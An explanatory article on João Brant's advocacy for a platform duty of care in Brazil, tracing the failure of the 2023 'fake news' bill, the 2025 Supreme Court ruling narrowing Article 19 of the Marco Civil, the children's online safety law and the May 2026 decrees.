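# João Brant's advocacy for platform and AI regulation in Brazil

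## Who is João Brant, and what does Brazil's Secretary of Digital Policy do?

João Brant is a Brazilian specialist in communications policy who has served as Secretary of Digital Policy since January 2023. His office is part of the presidency's Social Communication Secretariat (SECOM), which runs government communication for President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. As secretary, he has argued that digital platforms, which host and rank what their users publish, should be legally required to act in advance against serious harm. Brazil's framework law for the internet, the Marco Civil of 2014, instead generally made a platform liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. Much of Brazilian digital policy since 2023 has been a debate over how far to move from that rule.

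The secretary is a senior appointee who answers to a minister. Brant cannot vote in Congress or punish a company, so his influence depends on persuading the people who can.

### From Intervozes to the presidency

Brant earned a degree in radio and television from the University of São Paulo in 2001 and a master's in communications regulation from the London School of Economics in 2006. He also helped found Intervozes, a Brazilian collective that campaigns for a "right to communication". Advocates of this right hold that people without access to a media channel or an internet connection can make little use of free speech, even if no one censors them. They therefore see media ownership as a question of free expression as well as economics.

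Brant managed projects at Intervozes from 2004 and coordinated the organisation from 2007 to 2012, according to SECOM's *Currículo*, his official CV. SET's *João Brant*, a biography from Brazil's society of television engineers, says he spent ten years in civil society and lists his subjects as free expression, telecommunications infrastructure and internet rights.

Brant entered government in 2013 as an adviser to São Paulo's municipal culture secretariat. In 2015 he became executive secretary of the federal Ministry of Culture, the post directly below the minister. There he saw a first attempt to regulate a digital service fail. A film policy council approved the outline of a law on video streaming in 2015, and the president's chief-of-staff office cleared a bill in 2016. But President Dilma Rousseff was impeached before the public consultation could start, and the next government had different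 plans.

While he was out of office, Brant researched concentration in internet services for OBSERVACOM, a Latin American media-policy observatory. He finished a doctorate in political science at the University of São Paulo in 2018. *João Brant*, his profile at the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), where he teaches, also lists consulting for UNESCO, the UN Development Programme and the Ford Foundation. In 2021 and 2022 he ran Desinformante, a project on disinformation.

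### What he argued before he took office

In *Caminhos para enfrentar os desafios nas comunicações, com vistas à democratização*, Ramos and Martins (2022) interviewed Brant at length for the journal Eptic, the year Lula won back the presidency. Brant didn't have to defend a government's position at the time, so the interview is a good baseline for comparison with his later statements in government.

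Brant argued that professional journalism organised what the public saw from the end of the Second World War until about 2010. Broadcasters had a commercial interest in reaching mass audiences, which pushed them towards common standards for handling news. After the smartphone arrived, platforms provided a useful service by sorting an internet that had grown too large to browse. They also discovered that exploiting human psychology kept people engaged. Every click produced data that improved the feed, which then drew more clicks. Brant called this loop economically virtuous for the companies and socially vicious for everyone else. Borrowing loosely from Hobbes, he said society had slid back into a digital "state of nature", having dropped the old contract without writing a new one.

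Brant conceded that Brazil's old media order badly lacked pluralism and diversity, but he thought it gave people information they could mostly rely on. He gave no figures for this, and it is a generous view of the Brazilian press. His case rests mainly on the claim that disinformation is a consequence of how platforms work. If that is right, going after individual falsehoods will not do much to reduce it.

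Brant defined disinformation broadly, as false or misleading information that someone distributes to reach many people, usually for political or economic ends. He rejected the usual English distinction between disinformation (deliberate) and misinformation (innocent), because people who pass on a falsehood in good faith are still part of the system that spreads it. His preferred remedy targeted the company rather than deleting posts or punishing the people who wrote them, which would be alarming under such a wide definition.

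Brant pointed to the European Union's Digital Services Act, the EU's new law on how platforms handle content, which requires platforms to assess the risks they create. He said that if a system produces the same bad results every day whatever goes into it, "the problem is the system", and the company should have to show that it is changing that system. He described removing false items one at a time as "drying ice", a Brazilian idiom for futile work. He was not sure the European approach would work, because risk assessment could turn out strong or weak depending on the regulator, and he said nobody yet knew which.

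He praised the same European law for starting from rights. He said free expression has an individual and a collective dimension, and that both need to be reconciled with privacy, human dignity and the protection of children and consumers. This is recognisably the Intervozes position that listeners also have a stake in free expression, which a regulator may act to protect.

Brant also argued that regulation should address market concentration. Facebook and Google, he said, had spent a decade buying companies to stop competitors from growing, and ordinary competition law treated those purchases as legitimate. He therefore favoured sector-specific rules, like those in the EU's Digital Markets Act, and wanted them to explicitly protect democratic debate as well as market efficiency. He added that Brazil could again be a "free rider" on European regulation, since its data protection law had met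 less resistance because companies were already adapting their products to the European one.

Brant's ideal for enforcing such rules was a single long-lasting framework for all "electronic social communication", a term in the Brazilian constitution that could cover both broadcasters and platforms. If that proved politically impossible, he would split the problem as the EU had done, with one regime for streaming and a new body for platforms. He also considered building on Anatel, the telecommunications agency, which had the advantage of already existing. But he expected civil society to object, and he saw a risk that an agency used to regulating telecoms would regulate platforms too rigidly.

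Brant strongly criticised PL 2630, the platform bill known as the "fake news" bill. He said that after two years of discussion, Brazil had not produced proposals robust enough for the problem, partly because nobody could say which body should apply new rules while Jair Bolsonaro was president. He blamed politicians for wanting quick, simple answers and his own field for failing to recognise how urgent the problem was.

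Brant brought some of these ideas into government. The argument about systems became the core of the duty of care he has advocated since 2023. He also kept his concern with sovereignty. In 2022 he was asking how Brazilian data could serve Brazil's development as well as foreign industries. In September 2026, looking back on almost four years in office, he told Bitencourt (2026), in *Soberania digital vai muito além da agenda regulatória*, that digital sovereignty goes well beyond regulation. The single framework for broadcasters and platforms did not carry over. Brazil has instead moved piece by piece, through a court ruling and a law on children's safety online, which is closer to the fallback he described in 2022.

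### What the secretariat can and cannot do

Lula created the post of Secretary of Digital Policy on his first day in office. Under the Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 11.362, de 1º de janeiro de 2023* (2023), as later amended, the secretariat formulates policy on free expression, information integrity, disinformation and online hate speech. It also proposes policies for digital communication services, studies their economic and social effects, supports media education and deals with international bodies. It has two departments, one for promoting freedom of expression and one for online rights and media education.

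In practice that means drafting, negotiating and representing. Brant's staff can write a proposal and take it to the other ministries, and SECOM's legal office checks whether it is constitutional. Only Congress can pass a bill into law. The president can issue a decree, but a decree of this kind can only fill in the details of an existing law. The secretariat's listed powers do not allow it to fine a company or order the removal of a post. They also do not cover competition policy, so the market-power half of Brant's 2022 argument depends largely on other parts of government.

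The office's lack of enforcement powers matters more than it might elsewhere because the office is part of SECOM. SECOM also supervises federal advertising, calls the compulsory broadcasts that every radio and television station must carry, and runs the government's social media accounts. Since March 2024, a secretariat neighbouring Brant's has been responsible for countering disinformation about the federal government's own policies. A body with those duties would make a poor regulator of online speech, and anyone who distrusts the government has an obvious reason to ask who will regulate it.

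Brant also shares the field with a long list of colleagues:

- The Ministry of Justice and the Attorney General's office work with him on disinformation and hate speech. Justice has a digital rights secretariat of its own, the Secretaria Nacional de Direitos Digitais, with units for data protection, digital services, children's safety online and age ratings.
- The Ministry of Human Rights is his partner on children's rights online. Together with Justice and the ministries for women and racial equality, it also helps him support victims of online abuses.
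- Culture, Education and Foreign Affairs are his partners on Brazilian content, media education and international work respectively.
- The Ministry of Communications, despite its name, is mainly a ministry of infrastructure. The Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 11.335, de 1º de janeiro de 2023* (2023) gives it telecommunications, broadcasting and the post.
- The data protection authority, ANPD, now oversees platforms' duties, which makes it the enforcer that Brant's office is not.

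In 2022, Brant said that some part of government needed a view of the whole. His complaint still applied in 2026. In *Soberania digital*, Görgen and Cravo (2026) treated Lula's re-election as a chance to build a system that could carry out the full digital agenda. A month later, in *Miriam Belchior ganha força para comandar supersecretaria digital de Lula*, Queiroz (2026) described that agenda as scattered across ministries and parties.

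### The rule he wanted to change

Article 19 of the Marco Civil determined when a platform had to pay for harm that a user's post caused.

Suppose a dentist in Recife finds a post that falsely accuses her of operating without a licence. She reports it to the platform, but a moderator decides that it doesn't break the platform's rules and leaves it up, and patients cancel their appointments. Under Article 19 as Congress wrote it, the platform owes her nothing at this stage, however clear her complaint or large her losses. She can sue the author if she can identify them.

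She has to ask a judge to order the platform to remove the post. The judge can issue a provisional order if the matter is urgent, but any order must identify the specific material and set a deadline. If the platform complies in time, it owes her nothing, even if the post has been up for months. The platform becomes liable only if it misses the deadline. If someone uploads the same accusation at a new address, she may have to go back to court.

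Article 19 had exceptions. For sexual images published without consent, a notice from the victim was enough, and copyright followed separate rules. Platforms could also still remove anything their own terms prohibited.

Congress wrote Article 19 to ensure freedom of expression and prevent censorship, a purpose stated in the article's opening words. If a complaint alone triggered liability, a company would risk a lawsuit by keeping a lawful post and almost nothing by deleting it. The safest policy would be to delete whatever anyone complained about, and the people with most reason to complain include politicians and businesses facing criticism. Before 2014, Brazilian judges had no statute on this question, and some held companies liable for ignoring a complaint. Under Article 19, only a court could decide whether speech was illegal.

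Silva, Chiarini and Gaspar, writing for the federal research institute IPEA, divide platform regulation into two phases. The early phase was concerned with fundamental rights and was fairly permissive towards companies. The later phase is stricter and concerned with economic power, sovereignty and national security. Article 19 fits the early phase well.

Brant's 2022 argument shifts the focus from individual posts to the systems that spread them, but it does not really answer the worry about over-removal. Article 19 deals with one post at a time, after the damage, so it does not address the complaint that a recommendation system spreads thousands of similar posts every day. The hardest question his proposal faces is whether a duty aimed at systems would avoid the old incentive to delete too much or bring it back in another form. Article 19 stood until 2025, when the Supreme Federal Court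 (STF), Brazil's constitutional court, narrowed it.

### 8 January 2023

A week after Lula's inauguration, supporters of Bolsonaro, who had lost the election, stormed and vandalised Congress, the STF and the presidential palace in Brasília. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (CIDH, 2025) calls the attack an attempted coup in its special rapporteur's report on free expression in Brazil, but notes that Brazilians disagree about the event and the state's response.

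The government's interest in regulating platforms predates the attack. *Desafios da regulação digital* (Kira and Coutinho, 2023) cites press coverage from November 2022 of the transition team's plans for platform regulation, and coverage from 1 January of Brant's appointment. An open letter from the same November, *Comunicação Democrática é Vital para a Democracia* (2022), called for platform rules on the European model, with an emphasis on stopping technology giants from forming oligopolies.

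The attack made regulation more urgent and, to some extent, changed its focus. The rioters had organised largely in public view, through social networks and messaging apps, and a rule that required a court order for each post looked poorly suited to that. In February Lula wrote to a UNESCO conference in Paris that the attack was the culmination of a long campaign built on lies and disinformation. Illegal content became the top priority, and market power a lower one. The government wanted a law quickly, and the bill closest to a vote was PL 2630, which Brant had found too weak less than a year before.

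## Why does Brant want a duty of care for platforms, and why did the 2023 bill fail?

Brant set out his case in March 2023, two months after the riots, in an interview with Reuters on the 17th and at a public hearing of the STF on the 28th. The court was considering whether Article 19 was constitutional. The hearing concerned two old lawsuits, one about a fake Facebook profile and the other about a community on Orkut, a former Google social network, whose members attacked a teacher. Speakers also debated the bills before Congress, as Pontes (2023) reported for the state news agency, Agência Brasil.

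### The argument he took to the court

Brant told the judges that the current model "authorizes the omission of digital platforms", according to Secom's *Brazil asks for more accountability from digital platforms* (2023). He first argued that platforms are "not mere spectators", because they moderate posts and design the algorithms that decide what each user sees. In 2022 he had told Ramos and Martins that this matters because posts that excite a crowd get the most visibility, which gives anyone who wants a large audience a reason to be more inflammatory.

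Brant also said that companies have "no obligation to act against illegal and harmful content", even though only they can. Article 19 let platforms remove such content but gave them no legal reason to spend money removing it.

Brant concluded that platforms should have to take care that illegal content does not spread. He did not want "a 180-degree turnaround" in the law, and he rejected full strict liability, under which a company pays for any harmful post whether or not it was at fault. That would treat every user's post as if the platform had chosen to publish it, which he said would damage free expression and access to information.

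Brant's best evidence was a study of TikTok. Researchers created profiles posing as 13-year-olds, and within ten minutes TikTok was showing them content that promoted suicide and violence. A court order against one video would have done little, because TikTok would have kept showing them others.

His other examples give less support to a duty aimed at systems. NetLab, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, found at least 185 Facebook posts from around the time of the riots that disputed the presidential election result and attacked institutions, and 151 of them carried no warning. But disputing a result is not always a crime, and Brant was asking for action on illegal content. He also cited a video from 3 January that urged people to besiege Congress. Users reported it seven times, and Meta's human reviewers left it up. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's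 moderation decisions, later ruled against Meta, according to *The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil* (2025), a book chapter on Brazilian platform law. A simpler rule that made platforms liable after a complaint would also have covered this case.

The companies said they already acted. At the hearing, Meta (2023) spoke of the platforms' "supposed inertia". Google (2023) told the court it had removed more than a million YouTube videos in Brazil in 2022 for breaking its policies. In the year to June 2022, it had received only 1,724 court requests to remove content. These figures show that Google moderated a great deal without court involvement, but not how much illegal material it missed. They also don't answer Brant's point about obligation, because a company that moderates voluntarily can stop. *Duty of care and regulation of digital platforms* (Brito Cruz, Kira and Hartmann, 2025) points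 out that by January 2025 Meta had decided to stop moderating some content that may be illegal in Brazil.

NIC.br, which runs the registry for Brazilian web addresses, defended Article 19 before the court on narrower grounds. It compared basic internet services to the makers of pen and paper, who are not responsible for what a book contains. A publisher who selects the content takes on some responsibility. This is compatible with Brant's view, since a platform that ranks posts falls somewhere between a paper maker and a publisher.

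### Paid content

Brant wanted to go further for advertising and promoted posts. He told Reuters that the government was considering a regulator to hold platforms, rather than users, accountable for content that earns revenue, according to VOA's *Brazil Looks to Regulate Monetized Content on Internet, Official Says*. "For them to have zero responsibility for that content is very bad," he said in the interview, which the Latin Times also covered.

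A platform cannot plausibly say that it never noticed an advertisement, as it might about one user's post among millions, because it accepted the advertiser's money and showed the advertisement to users. Over-removal is also less worrying with advertisements, since an advertiser the platform rejects can usually still post the same message without paying.

Brant's wording was imprecise. Eleven days after complaining of "zero responsibility", he told the STF that platforms were "already accountable for the advertising they accept". The two statements are consistent only if he meant at the hearing that platforms choose which advertisements to run, not that they are legally liable for them. "Monetized" content is also a very broad category, since platforms sell advertising around much of what users post for free. The government's later text was narrower and covered content that someone had paid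 the platform to distribute.

### How a duty of care works

For ordinary posts, Brant proposed a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps in advance against serious harms listed in the law. Each company has to study how its service could spread those harms, including through its recommendations and advertising, and take measures to reduce the risk. It publishes reports on what it did, and a regulator judges whether the effort as a whole was adequate. Brant told Reuters that the regulator would "not deal with individual content published by users", which he wanted to leave to the courts.

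In early 2023, Brazil faced a wave of posts inciting attacks on schools. Such a wave illustrates how a duty of care differs from the alternatives. Suppose that over one weekend users publish 4,000 posts praising an attacker and urging others to copy him.

Under court-order liability, a prosecutor has to go through the same steps as the dentist in Recife, but for thousands of posts at once. However, a judge reviews the material, so if a frightened parent repeats a threat in order to warn other families, that post will probably stay up.

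Under notice-based liability, a complaint is enough, so removal is much faster. But this model gives platforms the incentive to over-delete that Congress wanted to avoid in 2014, and they may also remove the parent's warning. Platforms also have no legal reason to look for posts that nobody has reported.

Under a duty of care, the regulator looks at the company's preparation and response, including whether it planned for copycat threats, had enough moderators who understood Portuguese, and recommended the posts to teenagers. A company that missed 50 of the posts might still pass, while one that deleted every reported post might fail if its system kept recommending new ones. The drawback is that "adequate" is a matter of judgement, so the outcome depends heavily on who makes that judgement.

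### What the government put into the bill

PL 2630 gave the government a way to put this into law. The Senate had passed a version in 2020, and the Chamber's 2021 draft relied mostly on transparency, self-regulation and fair procedures for users. A substitute text in April 2023 went much further. According to IDP (2023), a Brasília law school, it contained four kinds of liability: the duty of care, and rules on paid content, systemic risks and imminent danger of serious harm. Orlando Silva of the Communist Party of Brazil was the bill's rapporteur, the deputy responsible for the Chamber's version.

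Brito Cruz and colleagues attribute the duty of care section to a suggestion from the executive branch but do not name Brant. Silva told IHU (2024), a Jesuit university institute, that the bill's concepts came from EU and German law, Brazilian academics, international experts and UN documents. The text closely matches what Brant had proposed in March, and his office's job included writing such proposals. This is good evidence that he influenced it, though it does not show which parts he wrote.

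The duty covered content that might amount to certain crimes, including attacks on the democratic state, terrorism, incitement to suicide, crimes against children and racial discrimination. The regulator would look at a company's risk assessments, transparency reports and handling of complaints, and base any penalty on the company's overall effort. Fines could reach 50 million reais per infringement. Non-profit encyclopedias, online shops and closed video meetings were exempt.

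PL 2630 gave less weight to Brant's older concern with market power, since the risks it required platforms to assess mainly involved illegal content and fundamental rights. USP's *Marco Civil da Internet artigo 19 e nova regulação das plataformas digitais* (2023) had argued that a duty of care could also promote competition by making dominant companies address the risks they create for markets.

An article of the bill, quoted by IAB (2023), Brazil's lawyers' institute, would also have made platforms jointly liable for harm from individual users' posts if the posts' distribution was paid for or if the platform breached its duty of care. Brant had wanted the rule on paid distribution. According to *The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil*, liability for breaching the duty of care applied during a "crisis protocol", a renewable thirty-day period that the authorities could start if a risk was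 imminent or a company had responded badly. During a protocol, a platform could owe damages for particular posts without having disobeyed a court order.

### The objections

This revived the worry about over-removal that had led Congress to write Article 19. In a crisis, a company cannot know whether an official or a judge will later consider its efforts adequate, so the safe choice is to delete anything doubtful. The pressure to delete would be greatest when people most needed to discuss what was happening.

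Brant replied that the duty concerns the whole system, and that he opposed strict liability for the same reason his critics did. This is a reasonable answer on the fines. The draft also gave users procedural rights when a platform removed their posts, and required platforms to assess risks to free expression as well as risks from illegal content. But his reply does not address the damages available during a crisis protocol, which depended on the harm that individual posts had caused.

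Critics also thought the categories were too vague. The draft covered content that "may constitute" a listed crime, but a moderator often cannot tell from a post whether every element of a crime is present. A court can hear evidence on whether an angry call to surround a government building is a protest or part of a coup, while a moderator may have only a few minutes to decide. The political news site Congresso em Foco reported that evangelical deputies feared platforms would remove comments on Bible passages as offensive to LGBT people. At a workshop of 28 specialists that Brito Cruz and colleagues held in November 2024, some participants said an unclear duty would encourage arbitrary and overcautious moderation. Some also questioned whether the Portuguese phrase *dever de cuidado* had a suitable equivalent in Brazilian law.

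Brant said in March that the duty would cover only content already illegal under Brazilian law. That doesn't settle how sure a company must be that a post is illegal before it acts.

Another objection was that the duty would let the state control speech indirectly. An official could get a critic's post removed without ordering it, by hinting that the platform's overall efforts looked inadequate. Such pressure would be hard to challenge in court because there might be no formal decision about the post.

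The government's response to the school attacks gave this objection some support. In April 2023 the Ministry of Justice, not Brant's office, issued an ordinance based on consumer law that imposed a "general duty of safety and care" on social networks. The ministry could demand risk reports and order crisis measures. João Archegas, interviewed by Fundação Tide Setubal, objected that Congress had not enacted such a duty and that a ministry could not create one alone. The government later said it had requested the removal of "hundreds" of posts, accounts and channels. It refused requests to see the companies' risk assessments, according to *The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil*.

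Under the first Brazilian duty of this kind, officials were soon asking for the removal of individual posts, largely out of public view. This was very close to what Brant had said a regulator would not do, although it was one emergency under a hurried ordinance, and a statute with an independent regulator might work differently. His answer to the general objection was to keep decisions about individual posts with the courts. The government's text also provided for an autonomous supervisory body, which the government wanted to fund through a levy on platforms, as Rede Onda Digital's *PL das Fake News* reported.

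The last objection was that SECOM, the government's communication office, was helping to write the rules. Even if another body enforces the law, SECOM can influence which harms it lists and how independent the regulator is. A future government could use the same position with worse intentions.

Brant does not seem to have answered this directly. In his presentation *Integridade da Informação na agenda do Governo Federal e no G20*, Brant (2024) appealed to the collective dimension of free expression. That helps explain why he thinks government has a role, but not why the president's communication office should have it. He came closest to an answer in a May 2026 speech to Congress's advisory council on communication, transcribed by Senado Federal (2026). He said that government can both help and hinder press freedom and must help more than it hinders, and that balanced regulation protects the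 press. He admitted people could spend a semester debating what "well regulated" means.

### How the bill fell

The bill lost its supervisory body first. Opponents called it a "ministry of truth", and Silva dropped it in late April after hours of negotiation. He warned that the bill still had to specify who would enforce the rules, because courts acting alone might interpret them differently. The concession was meant to calm fears of government control, but it made them more reasonable, because the revised text named no agency and left the president free to give the new powers to any part of the executive.

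The Chamber had meanwhile voted to treat the bill as urgent, which let it skip the usual committee stage, and the Chamber's leaders planned a final vote for 2 May. *Soberania nacional e os desafios da regulação das plataformas digitais* (Galdino, 2025) quotes an open letter in which Google complained that deputies had added new provisions in a hurry, without broad public discussion. Google had an obvious interest in delay, but the complaint was fair. Although Congress had been discussing the bill for three years, the duty of care had been in it for only a few weeks.

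On 1 May Google put a line on its Brazilian search page claiming that the bill could increase confusion about what was true or false, with a link to an article by the company's head of government relations. According to Cleber Toledo's *Secretaria Nacional do Consumidor exige que Google também divulgue argumentos a favor*, the consumer protection secretariat at the Ministry of Justice treated this as disguised political advertising and ordered Google to label it and publicise arguments in favour of the bill. Google removed the link soon afterwards. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the STF also ordered Google to take down its article. He told Meta and Spotify to remove advertisements and texts that called PL 2630 "the censorship bill", or pay 150,000 reais an hour.

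The vote never took place. The Speaker of the Chamber, Arthur Lira, took the bill off the agenda on 2 May at Silva's request. The following week, Telegram told its Brazilian users in a message that the bill would give the government censorship powers. Moraes threatened to suspend the service unless it deleted the message and sent users a correction he had written. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing newspaper, described the two campaigns as attempts to manipulate public opinion.

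A company creates a real problem when it campaigns against its own regulation through a service that millions of people rely on. But the official response helped the bill's opponents. They had been saying that the state wanted to decide what people could say online, and then a judge ordered companies to delete material because it called the bill censorship. Brant did not issue these orders, but they made it harder for him to persuade people.

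The government next tried to pass one part of the bill separately through PL 2370, a copyright bill that would have made platforms pay for journalism. In December 2023, Brant said the government wanted to keep such payments from creating media monopolies, according to Congresso em Foco's *Governo busca projeto equilibrado para remuneração ao jornalismo* (2023). PL 2370 stalled over a separate dispute about what streaming services should pay artists.

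In June 2024 Lira shelved PL 2630, saying that the accusation of censorship had "contaminated" it, and set up a working group on platform regulation. Latinoamérica21's *Regulation of Digital Platforms in Brazil on the Verge of Succumbing* calls this a common tactic of politicians who don't really intend to solve a problem. The bill still appeared in CNMP's *Agenda Legislativa* (2026), which lists legislation that Brazil's council of public prosecutors is tracking.

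Cesarino and Arruda (2025), in *Da regulação de plataformas à soberania digital*, blame the defeat on heavy lobbying by technology companies and the pro-Bolsonaro far right. Lobbying clearly mattered, but it does not fully explain the defeat. Silva gave up the supervisory body before Google changed its search page, and the evangelical caucus, one of the main centres of opposition in the Chamber, had its own objections. Silva continued to defend an autonomous regulator but admitted at Festival 3i, a journalism event, that the Chamber would not approve one, as Congresso em Foco reported. The lack of a regulator was a serious problem for Brant's proposal in particular, because a judge can enforce a rule about a single post, but a duty to run a whole system responsibly needs a regulator that can inspect it. The government never found one that a majority of deputies would accept.

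## How did platform duties become law after the bill failed?

While PL 2630 was stalled in the Chamber, disputes over X and Meta in 2024 and 2025 kept platform regulation in the news. In June 2025, the STF changed the law on platform duties.

### X and Meta

In April 2024 Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, accused Justice Alexandre de Moraes of censorship and said X would restore accounts that Moraes had ordered it to block. X closed its Brazilian office in August, which left nobody in the country to receive the court's orders. On 30 August Moraes suspended the service nationwide until it paid its fines, obeyed the orders and named a legal representative. A five-judge panel of the STF unanimously upheld the suspension. X complied, and Brazilians could use it again from 8 October.

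The court ordered this. Lula supported it publicly and Anatel passed the order on to internet providers, but Brant's secretariat has no say in such cases. The episode also gives little support to Brant's argument, because Moraes punished X for disobeying orders about particular accounts, which was unlawful long before anyone in Brazil proposed a duty of care. Moraes also threatened to fine people 50,000 reais a day for using a virtual private network to reach X, which made it easier to believe that the real aim was to control what Brazilians read.

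On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech about subjects such as immigration and gender. He also complained that secret courts in Latin America order companies to take content down. Responding the same day, Brant took the remark as an attack on the STF and described the announcement as an alliance between Meta and the incoming Trump administration against countries that try to protect rights online. In July the US government opened a trade investigation into Brazil's treatment of American social media companies (Martins, 2026, *What to Expect from Brazil on Tech Policy in 2026*).

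The Attorney General's office responded formally for the executive, giving Meta 72 hours to explain what would change in Brazil. Meta answered that its Brazilian fact-checkers would stay for now but that the looser speech rules already applied. The office objected that some of those rules conflicted with Brazilian law and held a public hearing, which the big platforms did not attend. The office had few other options, because no general law required Meta to moderate hate speech before a court ordered it to. Brant had pointed out this gap to the STF in 2023.

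### What the STF decided

In June 2025, by eight votes to three, the STF declared Article 19 partly unconstitutional because it no longer gave enough protection to fundamental rights and democracy. The judges left the article's text in place but greatly reduced what it covers. Their new rules apply until Congress passes a law on the subject, and they treat different kinds of content differently:

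| Content | When a platform is liable |
|---|---|
| Defamation and other crimes against honour | If it disobeys a court order, as before |
| Copies of a post that a court has already found offensive | If it ignores a notice; nobody needs a new order |
| Most other crimes and unlawful acts | If it ignores a notice |
| Advertisements, boosted posts and networks of bots | Even without a notice, unless it shows that it acted diligently and promptly |
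| Mass circulation of the most serious crimes | If there was a systemic failure |

The dentist in Recife still has to go to court to make the platform liable, because a false claim that she works without a licence is treated as an offence against her honour. Once a judge has ruled against the post, she can deal with copies by notifying the platform instead of suing again. If the accuser had paid to promote the post, the platform could be held liable even if she had not notified it.

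The judges kept the court-order requirement for honour cases, so much of the protection that Congress wanted in 2014 survives where it matters most for political debate.

The most serious category covers terrorism, incitement to suicide or self-harm, incitement to discrimination, crimes against women, sexual crimes against children and other vulnerable people, human trafficking, and crimes against the democratic state. The list is close to the one in the 2023 bill. Platforms have to act against this content before anyone complains, but one missed post does not make them liable for a systemic failure. For example, if a video encouraging self-harm stays up for an afternoon, the family of a child who saw it can send a notice, and the platform is liable if it does nothing. The family can argue that the system failed if hundreds of copies keep appearing and the platform keeps recommending them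 to teenagers. The company then has to show that its precautions were adequate.

Brant got most of what he had asked the court for in 2023, including a duty of care, stricter rules for paid content and no strict liability for ordinary posts. In *Brazil Moves to Increase Citizens' Security Online* (Santos and Brant, 2026), Brant and his deputy, Nina Santos, accept that Article 19 made sense in 2014 but argue that platforms have since become much larger and better at amplifying what users post. They say the new general rule, that a platform should act once someone notifies it of a crime, is similar to Europe's.

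That general rule goes further than the scheme Brant described to Reuters in 2023, which left decisions about individual posts to the courts. For most crimes, the company now makes the first decision, which brings back the incentive to over-delete that Congress wrote Article 19 to avoid. The ruling adds to that incentive by exempting platforms from damages when they remove a post under the duty of care, even if the user persuades a judge to restore it.

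The court published its full ruling only in November 2025. Bruna Santos of Witness, a human rights organisation, told Martins that the ruling still did not make clear when a platform is liable for failing to act, or how users should appeal against wrong decisions. She expected platforms to remove too much in order to be safe. She also thought the ruling gave the courts a firmer basis for intervening against disinformation during the 2026 election.

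### A law for children

Congress passed one platform law in 2025, a children's online safety bill that Senator Alessandro Vieira had introduced in 2022, before Brant's office existed. The bill gained momentum in August 2025, when a YouTuber known as Felca published a widely watched video about adults who profit from sexualised images of children on social media.

Opposition deputies said the bill would give the government power to censor and promised to obstruct the vote, according to Correio Braziliense's *Proteção infantil é aprovada* (2025). The censorship argument had worked in 2023, but this time the Chamber passed the bill, on 20 August, in a symbolic vote, which records no individual positions. The Senate approved the amended text a week later, and Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2628, de 2022* shows that it went to Lula for signature on 29 August.

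The law, known as the ECA Digital after Brazil's statute on children and adolescents, applies to any digital service that children are likely to use. Its main duties are specific:

- Services with content unsuitable for children have to check users' ages, and cannot simply ask them to confirm that they are adults.
- Social networks have to link the accounts of users aged 16 or under to a parent or guardian.
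- Companies may not profile children to target advertising at them.
- Games aimed at children may not sell loot boxes, which are paid prizes with random contents.
- Platforms have to remove content that violates children's rights after a notice from the victim, the family, prosecutors or a child-protection organisation.

Fines can reach 10% of a company's revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per infringement. Congress had given companies a year to prepare, but Lula vetoed that period and cut it to six months, so the duties began in March 2026.

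The ECA Digital was not Brant's bill, though he told Bitencourt in September 2026 that he counted it and the STF ruling among the gains of Lula's term. It follows his approach, since most of its duties concern how a service works and apply even if nobody complains about a post. It also helped with the problem that had sunk PL 2630, because deputies who would not create a regulator for speech in general were willing to have one for children's safety. Congress agreed that an autonomous authority should enforce the law, and the government gave the job to the ANPD, whose duties it soon expanded.

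### The decrees of May 2026

Lula signed Decrees 12.975 and 12.976 on 20 May 2026, and they took effect on 20 July. Santos and Brant present them as a way to put the STF ruling into practice, since Congress had legislated only for children.

Under the duty of care in Decree 12.975, platforms have to identify and manage the risks their services create and take adequate measures against the seven kinds of serious crime. According to *Regulation of digital platforms expands providers' obligations* (2026), a guide by the law firm TozziniFreire, a systemic failure requires a repeated pattern or unchecked mass circulation. The decree also requires companies to keep a legal representative in Brazil who can answer to judges and regulators, so a company that did what X did in 2024 would now be breaking this rule too.

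It also fills part of the gap that Bruna Santos had described. A notice must identify the offence, the exact address of the post and the person complaining. The platform must tell both that person and the user who posted the material what it decided, why, and how to challenge the decision. These rules should discourage vague mass complaints, and they give users a reason they can contest, but they don't change the financial incentive to delete posts.

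The advertising rules come closest to what Brant told Reuters he wanted in 2023, although the reason for them has shifted. He was then talking mainly about political content and disinformation. In 2026 he and Santos emphasised financial fraud, which they say many analysts describe as an epidemic in Brazil. Platforms must now check advertisements for fraud before they run, and keep data on each one for a year after it stops running so that victims and investigators can trace who paid. This is probably the easiest part of the framework to defend, since few people will defend fraud as free expression.

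Companies that keep data do not necessarily publish it, however. In August 2026 the government was still discussing rules on advertising transparency and access to platform data. Only companies that accepted paid election advertising then had to be transparent about advertisements, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula debate regulamentar acesso a dados e transparência de anúncios* (2026). Without access to platform data, outside researchers will find it hard to tell whether a company's precautions work, and the public will have to rely mostly on the companies' own reports and on the ANPD.

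The duty of care does not apply to email, video calls or private messages. This protects confidentiality, but it also means platforms have no such duty when people use private groups to organise something like the attack of 8 January.

Decree 12.976 deals with violence against women. Within two hours of a notice, platforms must remove intimate images published without consent. They must also mark the files so that their systems block new copies. The deadline for removal is six hours for plainly unlawful content that targets women and 24 hours for other cases. Platforms must tell users about Ligue 180, the national helpline for violence against women, and reduce the reach of coordinated attacks on women such as journalists and politicians. The decree also has rules on AI-generated intimate images.

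A two-hour limit makes sense for intimate images because copies spread quickly and a moderator can usually recognise the problem with little context. A six-hour limit is harder to justify for a heated post about a woman in politics, because distinguishing harassment from harsh criticism may depend on facts the moderator doesn't have.

### Can the ANPD stay out of individual posts?

The ANPD enforces the decrees, but it may not order a platform to remove a particular post. Santos and Brant say this distinction is essential to keep oversight from becoming a tool of censorship or political interference. It is also the clearest official answer so far to the critics of 2023. The Ministry of Justice's ordinance on school attacks had no such limit, and officials used it to ask for hundreds of removals.

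The ban binds the ANPD, but a minister's lawyer could presumably still send a platform a notice about a post, as anyone can. The platform would know that another arm of the same government was going to judge its overall performance. The ANPD will also have to look at individual posts as evidence, because assessing a moderation system requires checking what it left up and what it took down. A company could reasonably read the examples in a critical report as a list of things to delete. Publishing every notice from a public body would make this kind of pressure much easier to detect.

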